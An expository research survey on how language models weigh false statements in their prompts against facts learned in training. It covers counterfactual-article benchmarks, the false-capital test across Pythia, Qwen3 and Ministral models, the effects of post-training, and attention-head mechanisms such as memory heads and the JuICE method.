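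Each of the four types of question also has three kinds of answer. Some answers change when the names and numbers in the article change, and some stay the same. Other questions have no answer in the text, so the model should reply that it can't tell. Every article has one question for each combination of type and answer, twelve in total.

For each article, the researchers then made ten versions with every name, number and date replaced. Claude Opus 4.6 proposed the new names, and a web search confirmed that they didn't already exist. Software chose the numbers under rules that kept the text coherent. For example, if an article reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new figures also have to add up. The rules also kept dates in order and lifespans realistic. Fifteen people checked the questions and rules, and corrected almost half of the draft questions and answers.

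In one invented article, a country called Velanthor is liberated in 1938 and the "Sovereign Pact Stability Council" forms in 1949. One model answered 9 instead of 11 when asked how many years passed between the two events. The real article requires the same kind of subtraction, but neither invented event appears in the model's training data.

Tighidet and colleagues tested nine models and told them to use only the document. The first two columns of figures below give accuracy on all the questions. The third gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points, on arithmetic, temporal and inference questions whose answers depend on the replaced details. The last gives how often a wrong answer to one of those questions about an invented article matched the real article's answer.

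| Model | Real articles (%) | Invented articles (%) | Change on reasoning questions | Wrong answers that match the real article (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 95.7 | 92.3 | −7.8 | 2.0 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.7 | 90.3 | −8.0 | 1.3 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 91.8 | 88.8 | −6.6 | 1.2 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 90.8 | 87.7 | −7.0 | 2.2 |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 89.1 | 86.3 | −6.5 | 2.3 |
| Gemma-4-26B | 87.3 | 85.9 | −6.5 | 1.1 |
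| OLMo-3-7B-Think | 80.9 | 75.6 | −8.1 | 1.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 78.3 | 76.9 | −6.6 | 3.2 |
| OLMo-3-7B-Instruct | 69.3 | 66.4 | −7.8 | 2.5 |

All nine models did worse on the invented articles, and each model's drop on these reasoning questions was statistically significant. The largest drop on a single question type was 15.7 points, for OLMo-3-7B-Instruct on inference questions. When the answer was the same in both versions, only three of the nine models did significantly worse. Results were mixed on questions with no answer in the text.

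More reasoning didn't close the gap. GPT-OSS-20B scored 3.1 points higher on the real articles at its lowest reasoning setting and about 4.4 points higher at the two higher settings, but the difference between settings was not significant.

### Familiarity without recitation

Models rarely answered a question about an invented article with the fact from the real one. The 300 reasoning questions whose answers change had ten versions each, for a total of 3,000 test items. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 325 of these wrong, but only about seven of its wrong answers came from the real article. Its 7.8-point drop in accuracy amounts to about 234 extra errors. By the same calculation, answers taken from the real article make up less than a fifth of the extra errors for every model.

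But this is almost what one would expect, since nothing in an article about Velanthor would prompt a model to recall the original country. Recitation could also go unnoticed in the real articles, because a recited answer is correct there. A model that misread the text but remembered the fact would answer correctly on the real article and incorrectly on the invented version.

Tighidet and colleagues therefore ran a harder test on four models. They kept the real names in each article, such as Apollo, and changed only the numbers and dates. The names could lead a model to recall the answer it learned in training, which the text contradicted. They reported that the models still gave real-world answers only 2 to 3 percent of the time.

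That rate is an average over questions, and a question with no errors counts as zero, so the share of real-world answers among actual errors could be several times higher. The reported figure is also an upper limit on their share of all answers, right and wrong, so these models gave the real-world answer at most about 3 percent of the time. If the models recall facts just as readily when the text agrees with those facts, recall could explain up to about half of the drop for one model and less for the other three, and the rest must have another cause.

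Familiarity with a subject could help without supplying the answer. Someone who knows the Apollo programme can keep its missions and astronauts apart more easily than someone reading about it for the first time, and may notice when a calculation gives an absurd date. Something similar may be true of language models, but the experiments don't identify the mechanism. For OLMo-3-7B-Think, the articles whose names were most common in the training data did not show a larger drop, contrary to what a simple familiarity explanation would predict.

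Some of the loss may not involve reasoning. Extractive questions only require the model to find an answer and repeat it, yet GPT-OSS-120B lost 7.8 points on those whose answers had changed, almost as much as on the reasoning questions. Niu and colleagues found that models copy rare tokens less reliably than common ones, and they may have the same difficulty with invented names. But Claude Sonnet 4.6's loss on extractive questions was 3.1 points and not statistically significant, so unfamiliar names alone probably don't explain its larger loss on reasoning.

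Tighidet and colleagues also tried replacing only some of the names and numbers, which leaves familiar subjects with a mixture of true and false details. These mixed articles were only slightly harder than fully invented ones, though they should have been much harder if conflict with stored facts were the main problem. Claude's accuracy fell from 95.7 percent on the real articles to 91.9 percent with four fifths of the details replaced, then rose to 92.3 percent when everything was invented. Six of the seven models tested this way improved at that last step, by less than one point each. On these articles, losing familiar material lowered the models' accuracy far more than having to reason against it did.

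## Stating a false capital before asking for it

When a prompt states that the capital of Poland is London and then asks for the capital of Poland, a model can answer "London" just by repeating a word from the prompt. This makes it a poor test of reasoning but a convenient test of whether the model follows the prompt or its training, because researchers can run it on thousands of facts and change one thing at a time.

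Yu and colleagues introduced this prompt in 2023. They combined the capitals of 248 countries and territories, along with six alternative names, into 62,992 prompts. They ran these on six Pythia models, with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters, and on the four sizes of GPT-2. Each model wrote a sentence, which counted as an in-context answer if it contained "London" and as a memorized answer if it contained "Warsaw".

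Models gave the memorized answer more often when they were larger and when the country or the false city appeared often in the training text. Pythia-1.4B gave the memorized answer 43 percent of the time and the in-context answer 26 percent of the time. It gave neither answer the remaining 31 percent of the time, which is more than the maximum of one fifth implied by Yu and colleagues' general description of their models.

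In 2026 Fouilhé and colleagues repeated the experiment on 31 models, including two larger Pythia models and the newer Qwen3 and Ministral-3 families. Their capitals test has 47,299 prompts about 218 countries. They also added five kinds of fact from ParaConflict, a collection that pairs true facts with false alternatives: athletes' sports, books' authors, companies' headquarters, companies' founders, and official languages.

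### Common and rare facts

Yu and colleagues counted how often each country and city was mentioned in the Pile, Pythia's training set of 210 million documents. They then sorted the countries into ten groups, from least to most often mentioned. They paired every country with every capital, so the false capitals were no more common for often-mentioned countries than for rare ones. This lets them separate the effect of the country's frequency from that of the false capital's.

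The effect of the false city is more surprising. Models accepted a rarely mentioned capital, such as Micronesia's Palikir, as the false answer more readily than Beijing. If only copying mattered, we would expect the reverse, because Niu and colleagues found that models copy common tokens more reliably than rare ones. Perhaps models associate Beijing so strongly with China that they less readily accept it as another country's capital, but the experiment doesn't test this.

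The country may matter simply because the model never learned the capitals of rarely mentioned countries. Yu and colleagues used all the prompts with every model, whether or not it knew the capital. The replication helps test this explanation because it also measured what the models recall when nothing contradicts them. The table shows the percentage of cases in which nine of its models gave the memorized capital. The averages are calculated from the published figures for the ten groups of countries.

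| Model | Rarest tenth of countries | Fifth tenth | Most common tenth | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5.3 | 0.0 | 1.9 | 3.5 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10.8 | 36.6 | 67.1 | 38.8 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 18.2 | 76.5 | 80.2 | 64.3 |
| Pythia-12B | 10.9 | 37.7 | 74.5 | 43.9 |
| Qwen3-Base-4B | 2.0 | 5.9 | 65.9 | 21.1 |
| Qwen3-Base-14B | 25.3 | 31.8 | 24.0 | 27.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.4 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 1.3 |
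| Qwen3-32B | 11.4 | 12.6 | 9.3 | 12.1 |
| Ministral-3 Instruct 14B | 62.6 | 98.0 | 93.4 | 89.4 |

Pythia-12B gave the memorized answer about 31 percentage points less often on average for less common countries than for the most common ones. When the prompt contained no false statement, models of this size recalled at least 85 percent of the capitals. The capitals they missed can explain at most about 11 of the 31 points. A country's frequency therefore also seems to affect how easily the prompt overrides a capital that the model knows.

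Two other experiments support this. Du, Snæbjarnarson and colleagues (2024), in *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models*, asked Pythia models 122 kinds of question about real and invented people, places and other things, and put various sentences before each question. They defined the model's susceptibility for each subject as

H(answer | question) − H(answer | question, context)

where H is entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over different answers. Susceptibility is zero if the preceding sentence never changes the model's probabilities, and it grows as different sentences pull the answer in different directions.

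A model can't have learned anything about an invented person, so comparing real subjects with invented ones shows whether stored knowledge matters. In the Pythia model with 6.9 billion parameters, real subjects were significantly less susceptible than invented ones for 73 of the 122 kinds of open question. The smallest model, with 70 million parameters, showed no significant difference. Among real subjects, susceptibility fell as the subject and the right answer appeared together more often in the Pile, but the correlation was weak, at −0.23.

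*LMEnt* (2025) used more accurate counts of how often the subject and the answer appear together. It describes a set of small models trained only on Wikipedia, with software that finds every mention of a person or place, including indirect ones such as "his hometown". The researchers gave a 1-billion-parameter model prompts such as "The capital of France is Rome. The capital of France is". The model was most likely to give the false answer when the true answer had rarely appeared with the subject in training. It was also more likely to do so if the false answer itself had rarely appeared with the subject.

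The researchers kept only questions that the model had answered correctly at least once during training, so it may not have known the answer at the point they tested. Their results also show that the model learns some facts more firmly than others. At the end of training, the prompt more easily overrode facts that the model had repeatedly gained and lost.

### Models without a frequency effect

For their larger set of models, Fouilhé and colleagues estimated frequency from general web, Wikipedia and news text, because the newer models' training data is private. They found a clear frequency effect in 17 of the 31 models, but none in Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-32B or Qwen3-Base-14B. They suggest that models trained on far more text, such as Qwen3 with 36 trillion tokens compared with Pythia's 0.3 trillion, may learn even rare capitals so well that frequency stops mattering. Alternatively, their frequency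 estimate may not match Qwen3's training text.

A third explanation for Qwen3-14B is that it gave the memorized answer only 1.3 percent of the time, so the rate could hardly vary with frequency. Ministral-3 Instruct 14B is near the opposite limit, giving the memorized answer at least 80 percent of the time for nearly every group except the rarest. Qwen3-Base-14B is better evidence that the effect can disappear, because its average of 27.5 percent leaves room for a difference in either direction. Frequency may matter little in current assistants too. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* found that four of the five it tested followed the prompt about equally often for well-known and little-known facts.

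The effect also depends on what kind of text a model learns from. In *How Training Data Shapes the Use of Parametric and In-Context Knowledge*, Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025) trained models on data with different properties. A model learned to rely on memory for familiar facts and on the prompt for unfamiliar ones only if some facts were much more common than others, documents repeated information, and documents contradicted themselves to a moderate degree. Developers usually regard all three properties as flaws.

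### Larger models and what they know

Across the 31 models, Fouilhé and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.53 between the number of parameters and the share of memorized answers. A value of 1 would mean that every larger model gave more memorized answers than every smaller one. The table shows the results for each kind of fact.

| Kind of fact | Memorized answers, average of all models (%) | Correlation with model size |
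|---|---|---|
| Capitals | 30 | 0.48 |
| Athletes' sports | 22 | 0.80 |
| Authors of books | 18 | 0.81 |
| Company headquarters | 7 | 0.77 |
| Company founders | 7 | 0.81 |
| Official languages | 58 | 0.43 |

Larger models have learned more facts and so have more memorized answers to give, which explains part of this correlation. When the prompt contained no false statement, accuracy on all six kinds of fact rose from 13 percent in the smallest Pythia model to 53 percent in the largest, and from 28 to 64 percent in the Qwen3 base models.

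The correlation is strongest for authors and founders and weakest for capitals and official languages, which most of the models knew. Many of the smaller models had never learned the authors, so counting those models' answers as cases of the prompt overriding memory overstates the effect of model size.

The published averages give only a rough estimate of how often a prompt overrides facts a model has learned. Pythia-12B had learned 53 percent of the ParaConflict facts and gave the in-context answer to 81 percent of the prompts. Even if it gave the in-context answer for all 47 percent of the facts it hadn't learned, the remaining 34 percent must come from facts it had learned. The prompt therefore overrode at least 64 percent of the learned facts. The estimate is much less precise for Qwen3-Base-14B, which had learned 64 percent of the facts and gave the in-context answer 40 percent of the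 time. The prompt could have overridden anywhere from 6 to 63 percent of the facts it had learned.

The trend is also uneven within model families. In the replication, Pythia-2.8B, the largest Pythia model that Yu and colleagues tested, gave the memorized capital 64 percent of the time, while the two larger Pythia models did so only 34 and 44 percent of the time. If the original study had included Pythia models up to 12 billion parameters, it would probably have reported a less regular trend.

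The result also does not show that larger models generally give less weight to their prompts. *Generalization Dynamics of LM Pre-training* (2026) reports that when the examples in a prompt label positive film reviews as negative, small models keep the usual labels, while large ones often adopt the reversed ones.

### The wording after the false statement

Fouilhé and colleagues tried five endings for the prompt. After "The capital of Poland is London", the prompt continued with the original question or with one of four unfinished sentences:

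- "The capital of Poland is"
- "Poland's capital is"
- "I learned that the capital of Poland is"
- "Of course, the capital of Poland is"

The test compared the probabilities the model gave to the false capital stated in the prompt and the capital it had memorized. Qwen3-14B gave the memorized capital the higher probability 0 percent of the time with the question, 71 percent with the plain unfinished sentence, and 95 percent with "Of course". The paper's abstract gives 80 points as the largest effect of wording, but that figure probably comes from an earlier comparison that covered only Pythia. In the test on all 31 models, the differences were as large as 95 points.

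The wording must change how Qwen3-14B uses its knowledge of capitals, because the model can't have lost that knowledge with the question and regained it with "Of course". This fits the Bayesian account, in which a model infers what kind of text it is continuing. A statement followed by a question looks like a comprehension exercise, while "Of course" usually introduces something that everyone knows. The effect was much smaller in GPT-2, at 7 to 16 points, and in Pythia it grew with model size, from 23 to 90 points.

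The override rate therefore depends on the prompt's wording as well as the model. A researcher who used only the question would conclude that Qwen3-14B always gives the false capital stated in its prompt, while one who used only "Of course" would conclude that it almost never does.

When Fouilhé and colleagues negated the false statement, as in "The capital of Poland is not London", the smallest Pythia model still preferred the false city 97 percent of the time, compared with 96 percent for the original statement. This is strong evidence that the small model copies the city regardless of whether the sentence affirms or denies that it is the capital. The largest Pythia model preferred the false city 51 percent of the time after the original statement and 9 percent after the negated one, so its in-context answers must depend partly on what the sentence asserts.

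Repeating the false statement had a large effect in the other direction. When it appeared twice in a row, every Pythia model ranked the false city above the true one 85 to 97 percent of the time, and further copies added little. The Bayesian account predicts this, but induction heads could also cause it, since each copy gives them another "London" to repeat.

Adding emphasis seems to have less effect. In their 2024 tests of Pythia, Du and colleagues found that putting "Definitely" before the false statement made it more persuasive on yes-or-no questions, but not consistently when the model had to name the answer.

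### Unrelated text and supporting passages

In real use, a false statement usually comes with other text. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens of unrelated prose about plant cells between the statement and the question. In Pythia-2.8B, this raised the share of in-context answers from 29 to 93 percent. The share fell by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the 3-billion-parameter Ministral-3 base model, but rose by up to 23 in other models from the same two families.

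The position of the added text matters as well as its length. When the passage about plant cells came first and the false statement came just before the question, Pythia-2.8B gave the in-context answer only 41 percent of the time. Fouilhé and colleagues point out that this is the opposite of what we would expect if induction heads simply favoured the most recent statement. True statements about other countries' capitals, such as "The capital of Japan is Tokyo", generally made Pythia give the in-context answer less often. They may have made the prompt look like a list of real facts, or simply added more cities that the model could name.

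ParaConflict includes a longer version of each prompt, with about 120 tokens of invented evidence for the false claim. The longer prompts had a more consistent effect, raising the share of in-context answers in all 31 models, by a median of 19 percentage points. Qwen3-Base-8B went from 39 to 97 percent. Most of the others also ended above 90 percent, but the three Ministral-3 Instruct models reached only 71 to 76 percent.

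The longer prompts differ from the short ones in more than the evidence they add, so models may not be responding to the evidence. *Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026), which uses the same collection, prints examples of both. The short prompt states that Russia's capital is Tokyo, then starts the same sentence again and stops before the city. The long one adds that Tokyo is listed as the capital on an official government website and has a royal palace. It also ends differently, with a question and the beginning of an answer.

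The long prompts name the false answer three to five times, and a single repetition was enough to make Pythia give the in-context answer nearly every time. They also end with a question, which alone changed Qwen3-14B's preference by 71 points in the capitals test. Some of the effect may come from the evidence, but this comparison doesn't measure how much. A better control would name the false city just as often and end the same way, but give no reasons to believe the claim.

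### Before and after post-training

The replication found no consistent effect of post-training on how closely models follow their prompts, even though post-training teaches them to do what users ask. Averaged over the six kinds of fact, post-training lowered the share of memorized answers by 12.7 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 20.9 points in Ministral-3 Instruct.

A post-trained model and its base model learned most of their facts from the same text, so comparing them is better controlled than comparing a large model with a small one. Ministral-3 allows an even closer comparison because its developers released Instruct and Reasoning versions at each size. On capitals, memorized answers rose by 41.4 points in the Instruct models and fell by 13.8 in the Reasoning models. The difference must therefore come from the type of post-training or from how the models handled the test.

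Post-trained models normally receive markers that separate the user's message from the reply, but this test gave all the models plain text and stopped written answers after ten tokens. A reasoning model that starts by restating the problem may run out of tokens before naming either city. On average, the Ministral-3 Reasoning models gave 5.0 points fewer memorized answers than their base models but about as many in-context answers, so some answers had probably changed from the memorized city to neither city.

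Results also vary widely around the averages. For prompts about who wrote a book, post-training lowered memorized answers by 59.8 points in Qwen3-8B but raised them by 7.2 points in Qwen3-14B.

Pandere and colleagues found a more uniform effect in three smaller pairs of models. The table shows how often, in percent, each model gave the in-context answer before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that uses examples of instructions and good responses.

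| Model | Short statement, base | Short statement, tuned | Supporting passage, base | Supporting passage, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 67.5 | 26.3 | 98.3 | 95.4 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 64.5 | 22.0 | 100.0 | 87.8 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 87.0 | 36.9 | 99.7 | 99.2 |

Tuning lowered in-context answers by 41 to 50 points when the prompt contained only a short false statement, but by at most 12 points when it included a supporting passage. Pandere and colleagues conclude that tuning makes models less likely to accept a bare contradiction, but that a coherent text can still change their answers. They add that this offers some protection against a planted one-line falsehood but very little against a well-written false passage. It could also make a model reject a brief correction.

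These results may apply more to sport than to geography. The method required single-token answers, which left 764 prompts for Llama and Qwen. Of these, 532 were about which sport an athlete plays and only 20 were about capitals. As in the replication, the models received no chat markers.

The apparent disagreement about Qwen could come from the prompts' wording as well as from differences between the models. Pandere and colleagues' short prompts follow the false statement with an unfinished sentence, while Fouilhé and colleagues' main capitals test uses a question. Qwen3-14B gave almost opposite results with these two endings, so post-training could make memorized answers more common with one and less common with the other. Fouilhé and colleagues ran every model with every ending, so their data could be used to test this by comparing the base and post-trained versions separately for each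 ending.

### Changes during instruction tuning

Comparing a base model only with its finished version also misses changes during tuning. In *Context-Parametric Inversion*, Goyal, Baek and colleagues (2024) tuned Llama-2-7B, Pythia-6.9B and Mistral-7B on three common instruction datasets and tested them throughout the process. Reliance on the prompt first rose and then fell, even as scores on standard tests continued to improve. For Llama-2-7B, the average over their conflict tests rose from 30 to 60 percent and then fell to about 35, so measuring only at the start and end would have shown a slight increase.

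In one test, a passage of invented history implied that Lyon is the capital of France. To check whether the models relied less on the prompt because they had learned more facts during tuning, Goyal and colleagues removed the examples that mentioned countries or capitals from Alpaca, one of the instruction sets. These were about 5 percent of the set, and reliance on the prompt still fell without them. It also fell when they kept only the examples that came with a passage or other input, about 30 percent of the set.

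The decline almost disappeared when they removed the quarter of examples that the model could most easily answer without the accompanying text. One example is a question about which country Lionel Messi plays for. The accompanying summary of his career contains the answer, but the model already knows it.

Goyal and colleagues explain the rise and fall by which examples drive training at each stage. At first, the model makes its largest errors on examples it can answer only from the text, so training pushes it to attend to the text. Once it does this, most of the remaining improvement comes from examples where stored knowledge also helps, so training pushes it back towards memory. They prove this for a simplified one-layer transformer. For the full-sized models, their main evidence is the effect of removing the examples where stored knowledge also helps.

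Adding training examples with false contexts made a model tuned on Alpaca follow false biographies more often, but did not make it follow instructions to end a famous quotation with the wrong word more often. It also lowered the model's score on an ordinary reading test from 76 to 62 percent, probably because the passages in that test agree with the facts.

This work covers only instruction tuning, and its models are now old. Newer models also go through reinforcement learning, in which they try out responses and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Sanchez-Corcuera, Zulaika and colleagues (2026), in *RL Can Only Reinforce What It Sees Succeed*, studied its effect in a simple game where a key usually opens a chest, but occasionally the lock has changed and only another tool, such as a hammer, will work. They trained small models from scratch on 9 million games they generated themselves,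 so they could calculate exactly how much a player should trust the key after each failure.

For a lock that changes 5 percent of the time, the chance that it has changed is 21 percent after one failure and 57 percent after two. Before reinforcement learning, the probabilities the models gave the hammer nearly matched these, at 22 and 56 percent. Afterwards they were 10 and 77 percent. The models had become more likely to stick with what they had learned after one failure, which is weak evidence of a change, and more likely to abandon it after two, when switching was the better choice.

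But when the training games very rarely showed a timely switch, the models almost never tried the hammer, so it almost never earned a reward. With the standard amount of training, reinforcement learning then made them rely on the key even more. With four to eight times as much training, 15 of 20 runs learned to switch. The numbers don't apply to questions about capitals, because the evidence in this game is a failed action rather than a false sentence. But the results do show that the same training method can strengthen or weaken a model's reliance on what it learned earlier, depending on which choices earn a reward and how often the model tries them.

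## Changing the answer by rescaling one attention head

Behavioural tests show which answer a model gives, but not which parts of the model contribute to it. After testing models on prompts that state a false capital, Yu and colleagues looked for attention heads that pushed the model towards either the false capital or the one it learned in training. They then rescaled one head at a time and counted how many answers changed.

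### Head attribution

Because the residual stream is a sum, multiplying one head's vector by a token's column in the unembedding matrix shows how much that head adds to the token's score directly. This is head attribution, and for the Poland prompt it has four steps:

1. Run the model on the prompt and record the vector that the head writes at the last token.
2. Multiply this vector by the column for "London".
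3. Multiply it by the column for "Warsaw".
4. Subtract the second result from the first.

If h is the head's vector and u is a token's column, the result is

contribution = h · u(London) − h · u(Warsaw)

A positive number means that the head adds more to the score of the in-context answer, and a negative number that it adds more to the score of the memorized one. In an invented example with vectors of three numbers instead of the usual thousands, let h be (2, 1, −1), the column for "London" (1, 1, 2) and the column for "Warsaw" (2, 1, 1). The head adds 2 + 1 − 2 = 1 to the score of "London" and 4 + 1 − 1 = 4 to the score of "Warsaw". Its contribution is 1 − 4 = −3, so it favours "Warsaw", the memorized answer.

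A head that adds nothing to "Warsaw" and subtracts 3 from "London" also gets −3. Head attribution therefore can't distinguish a head that recalls the right city from one that only suppresses the wrong one. It also leaves out any effect the head has through later layers.

### Reversing a memory head

Pythia-1.4B has 384 attention heads. Yu and colleagues ran it on 100 prompts where it had given the memorized answer and 100 where it had given the in-context answer. The heads' contributions varied between prompts, but some consistently contributed more to the memorized answer and others to the in-context answer. Yu and colleagues called these memory heads and in-context heads. They multiplied the output of the strongest candidates by various factors and chose the memory head and the in-context head whose rescaling changed the most answers.

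Multiplying the output of one memory head in layer 15 by −0.7 gave the best result. Across all 62,992 prompts, in-context answers rose from 26 to 86.2 percent and memorized answers fell from 43 to 4 percent. How often a country appeared in the training text no longer made much difference.

A negative factor reverses the head's effect instead of just switching it off. In the example above, it turns a contribution of −3 into +2.1, so a head that favoured "Warsaw" now favours "London". The result shows that reversing this head can control the answer, but not that the head normally decides it.

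The reversal also changed how the model phrased its answers. The number that began with "The capital of", the country's name and "is", as the false statement does, rose from 7,961 to 57,440. Of those 57,440 answers, 92 percent gave the in-context city, and nearly all the in-context answers repeated the prompt's wording. Yu and colleagues suggest that the change made the model attend more to the prompt and copy from it. About a third of the gain in answers giving the in-context city came from prompts where the model had previously named neither city, often because it had only repeated the country's name.

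Pushing the model towards the memorized answer worked much less well. Turning up the memory head raised the share of memorized answers only from 43 to 50 percent. Yu and colleagues suggest this is because facts are also stored in the feed-forward layers, the parts of a transformer that process each token position separately. If those layers supply much of the fact, strengthening one attention head can do little to bring it out.

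The in-context head was less effective too. Turning it up raised in-context answers by 12 percentage points but lowered memorized answers by about 20, so more answers named neither city.

### A head for geography

To see what the memory head can write, Yu and colleagues applied singular value decomposition to its weights and listed the tokens that each direction promotes most. Many were geographical. One direction promoted "Italian", "Italy" and "Naples", and another "Greek", "Greece" and "Athens". They concluded that the head promotes geographical information rather than truth in general.

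For comparison, they examined an in-context head and found no clear theme. But they number the in-context head 19.14, 19.12 and 19.4 in different places, so this may not be the head they rescaled.

The memory head's effect did not carry over to CounterFact, a dataset of facts about many subjects, including companies and their products. Rescaling the same heads by the same factors made both in-context and memorized answers less common, and more answers matched neither. This suggests that the memory head is not a general switch between prompt and memory.

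With another sample of prompts, Yu and colleagues also found a memory head in layer 11 that had a similar effect on answers about capitals, but the tokens its weights favoured were harder to interpret.

### Memory heads that suppress copying

Some memory heads may work mainly by stopping the model from repeating the prompt. In *Competition of Mechanisms*, Ortu and colleagues (2024) tested GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B on prompts such as "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". A few heads had most of the influence on the answer. The main heads supporting "Google" attended to that word and copied it, while the heads supporting "Apple" mostly lowered the score of "Google".

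Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, tested whether these heads suppress false statements or repetition in general. They replaced the false answer in each prompt with the true one, then strengthened the heads' attention to it. If the heads suppressed only false statements, this should not have made correct answers less common, but it did. When they multiplied the attention by ten, both models gave the true answer less than 70 percent of the time. Pythia often wrote "the" or "also" instead.

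This could explain why reversing Yu and colleagues' memory head made Pythia-1.4B repeat the prompt's sentence so often, since reversing a head that suppresses copying would make it encourage copying. The geographical tokens in that head's weights don't rule this out, because the strongest memory head that Campregher and colleagues examined in Pythia-6.9B also had weights full of places and languages. But Campregher and colleagues didn't run their test on Yu and colleagues' head, so the connection is only plausible.

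In 62 percent of the prompts for GPT-2, the subject's name contains the true answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007". With the attention multiplied by ten, GPT-2 gave the true answer to 71 percent of these prompts but only 23 percent of the others. Much of what looked like recall in GPT-2 was therefore probably copying from the subject's name in the prompt.

Some heads had opposite effects for different kinds of answer. One head in Pythia-6.9B promoted the in-context answer for places and the memorized answer for languages. Its average contribution over the whole dataset was close to zero, so a search based on averages would have missed it.

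Newer models may not have such influential heads. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) repeated the experiment on Llama-3.1-8B. Disabling its main in-context head, or strengthening its two main memory heads, raised the share of memorized answers from 15 to only 22 percent. Either the model spreads this computation over more heads, or head attribution fails to find the important ones.

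They also tested GPT-2 with prompts that followed the false statement with a question instead of the same sentence left unfinished. The share of memorized answers was about 50 percent with the heads unchanged, compared with 5 percent for the original format. Strengthening two heads in the original format raised the share to 46 percent. Rewording the prompt evidently had about as much effect as strengthening the heads, although the two sets of prompts were not identical.

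### Heads that change roles

The strongest evidence against fixed roles for attention heads comes from *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models* (Li, Chen and Tong, 2025). Li, Chen and Tong created the ParaConflict collection and tested whether a head does the same thing with the collection's short false statements, with its supporting passages, and with prompts that contain no false statement.

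The heads of a small Gemma model were switched off one at a time, using questions about capitals. The table lists the four heads whose removal most raised the probability of the in-context answer after a short statement. The figures are changes in probability. By this test, all four are memory heads.

| Head removed | Short statement: in-context | Short statement: memorized | Passage: in-context | Passage: memorized |
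|---|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 8, head 0 | +0.18 | −0.03 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Layer 15, head 6 | +0.16 | −0.04 | +0.08 | −0.04 |
| Layer 9, head 3 | +0.13 | −0.08 | −0.17 | +0.09 |
| Layer 13, head 5 | +0.11 | −0.03 | −0.13 | +0.07 |

With a supporting passage, removing either of the last two heads has the opposite effect, so they now act as in-context heads. Fouilhé and colleagues describe this as a role change after a slight change in the conflict. Replacing a single sentence with a whole passage isn't that slight a change, though the question is still about the same fact.

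Some of the reversal may come from general damage to the model. Li, Chen and Tong also removed whole layers and parts of layers. Almost every removal made the memorized answer less likely when the prompt contained no false statement, and more likely when it contained a supporting passage. We would expect this if removing any component weakened whichever answer was ahead. But general damage doesn't explain why the first two heads in the table kept their roles. Comparing the last two with randomly chosen heads would show how unusual their reversal is.

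Removing more heads did not always make the memorized answer more likely. Li, Chen and Tong ranked the heads whose individual removal raised the probability of that answer, then removed several at once. With a supporting passage, the probability rose from 0.03 to 0.12 when they removed the top-ranked head and to 0.24 when they removed the top three. When they removed the top ten, it fell back to 0.14.

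Their explanation is that a head's role depends on what earlier heads have written to the residual stream. They demonstrate this with a mathematical model of two layers, each with one head. The first head marks the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current one. The second head can either copy the marked token or recall the fact associated with the subject. It copies if

e^C₁ × C₃ > e^C₂ × C₄

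and recalls the fact if the right side is larger. C₁ and C₂ measure how strongly the second head attends to the marked token and to the subject. C₃ and C₄ measure how strongly it copies the token and recalls the fact.

Suppose C₁ is 2 and the other three are 1. The left side is about 7.4 and the right side is about 2.7, so the second head copies. If we remove the first head, no token is marked and C₁ effectively becomes 0. The left side falls to 1, and the second head now recalls the fact. Someone who classed both as in-context heads and removed both would remove the only head that could give the memorized answer.

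Li, Chen and Tong prove, in a simplified setting, that ordinary training can produce a second head of this kind. They use the term "superposition of contextual information and parametric memory" for one head having both roles.

### Running the model twice

Their remedy, JuICE ("Just Run Twice"), first tests each head on four examples with different degrees of conflict. It keeps only heads that never work against the desired answer, then selects a few of the best, such as five. Some of these need strengthening and others need weakening or reversing.

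The model then processes each prompt twice. On the first run, JuICE changes nothing and saves the selected heads' outputs. On the second run, it adds scaled copies of the saved outputs to those heads' new outputs, using negative factors for the heads it needs to weaken.

In the two-layer example, the second run subtracts the copying signal that the second head produced on the first run. With the first head's signal cancelled, the second head now recalls the fact, and this new output remains. Removing both heads would lose that output.

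The table shows how often two of the models gave the correct memorized answer, in percent, averaged over six kinds of fact. "Instruction" means the prompt included an instruction to answer from memory. "One run" means changing the selected heads without first saving their outputs.

| Model and prompt | Unchanged | Instruction | One run | Two runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, no false statement | 78.1 | 78.1 | 76.7 | 79.1 |
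| Gemma, short statement | 11.3 | 29.6 | 59.4 | 75.3 |
| Gemma, supporting passage | 0.2 | 10.5 | 52.7 | 73.4 |
| Llama-3-8B, no false statement | 78.7 | 78.7 | 80.2 | 84.5 |
| Llama-3-8B, short statement | 11.0 | 70.1 | 77.4 | 84.2 |
| Llama-3-8B, supporting passage | 0.4 | 3.7 | 73.7 | 84.7 |

With two runs, both models recalled nearly as many facts after a false passage as without one, so the passage hadn't erased the stored facts or made them inaccessible. Li, Chen and Tong selected the heads using only questions about capitals, yet the method also worked for sports, authors and companies. This is better evidence of a general mechanism than Yu and colleagues' single head. But these tests count only the memorized answer as correct, so they don't show whether the altered models could still use a passage when a question required it.

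JuICE also worked in the other direction, though its gains varied more between tests. Over five tests that count the in-context answer as correct, Llama-3-8B's average score rose from 43.4 to 66.8 percent. The largest part of that gain, a little under half, came from a test in which the model must end a proverb with an unusual word, where its score rose from 24.5 to 75.4 percent. On passages in which the researchers had replaced the real answer with another, its score rose only from 18.5 to 35.3 percent.

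### Where the two answers separate

The logit lens applies the step that turns the final residual stream into scores after an earlier layer, to estimate what the model would answer if it stopped there. Fouilhé and colleagues used it on 500 capital prompts, each in four versions that varied whether unrelated text was included and whether the false statement was affirmed or negated. In every model family they tested, the in-context and memorized answers separated decisively only in the second half of the layers.

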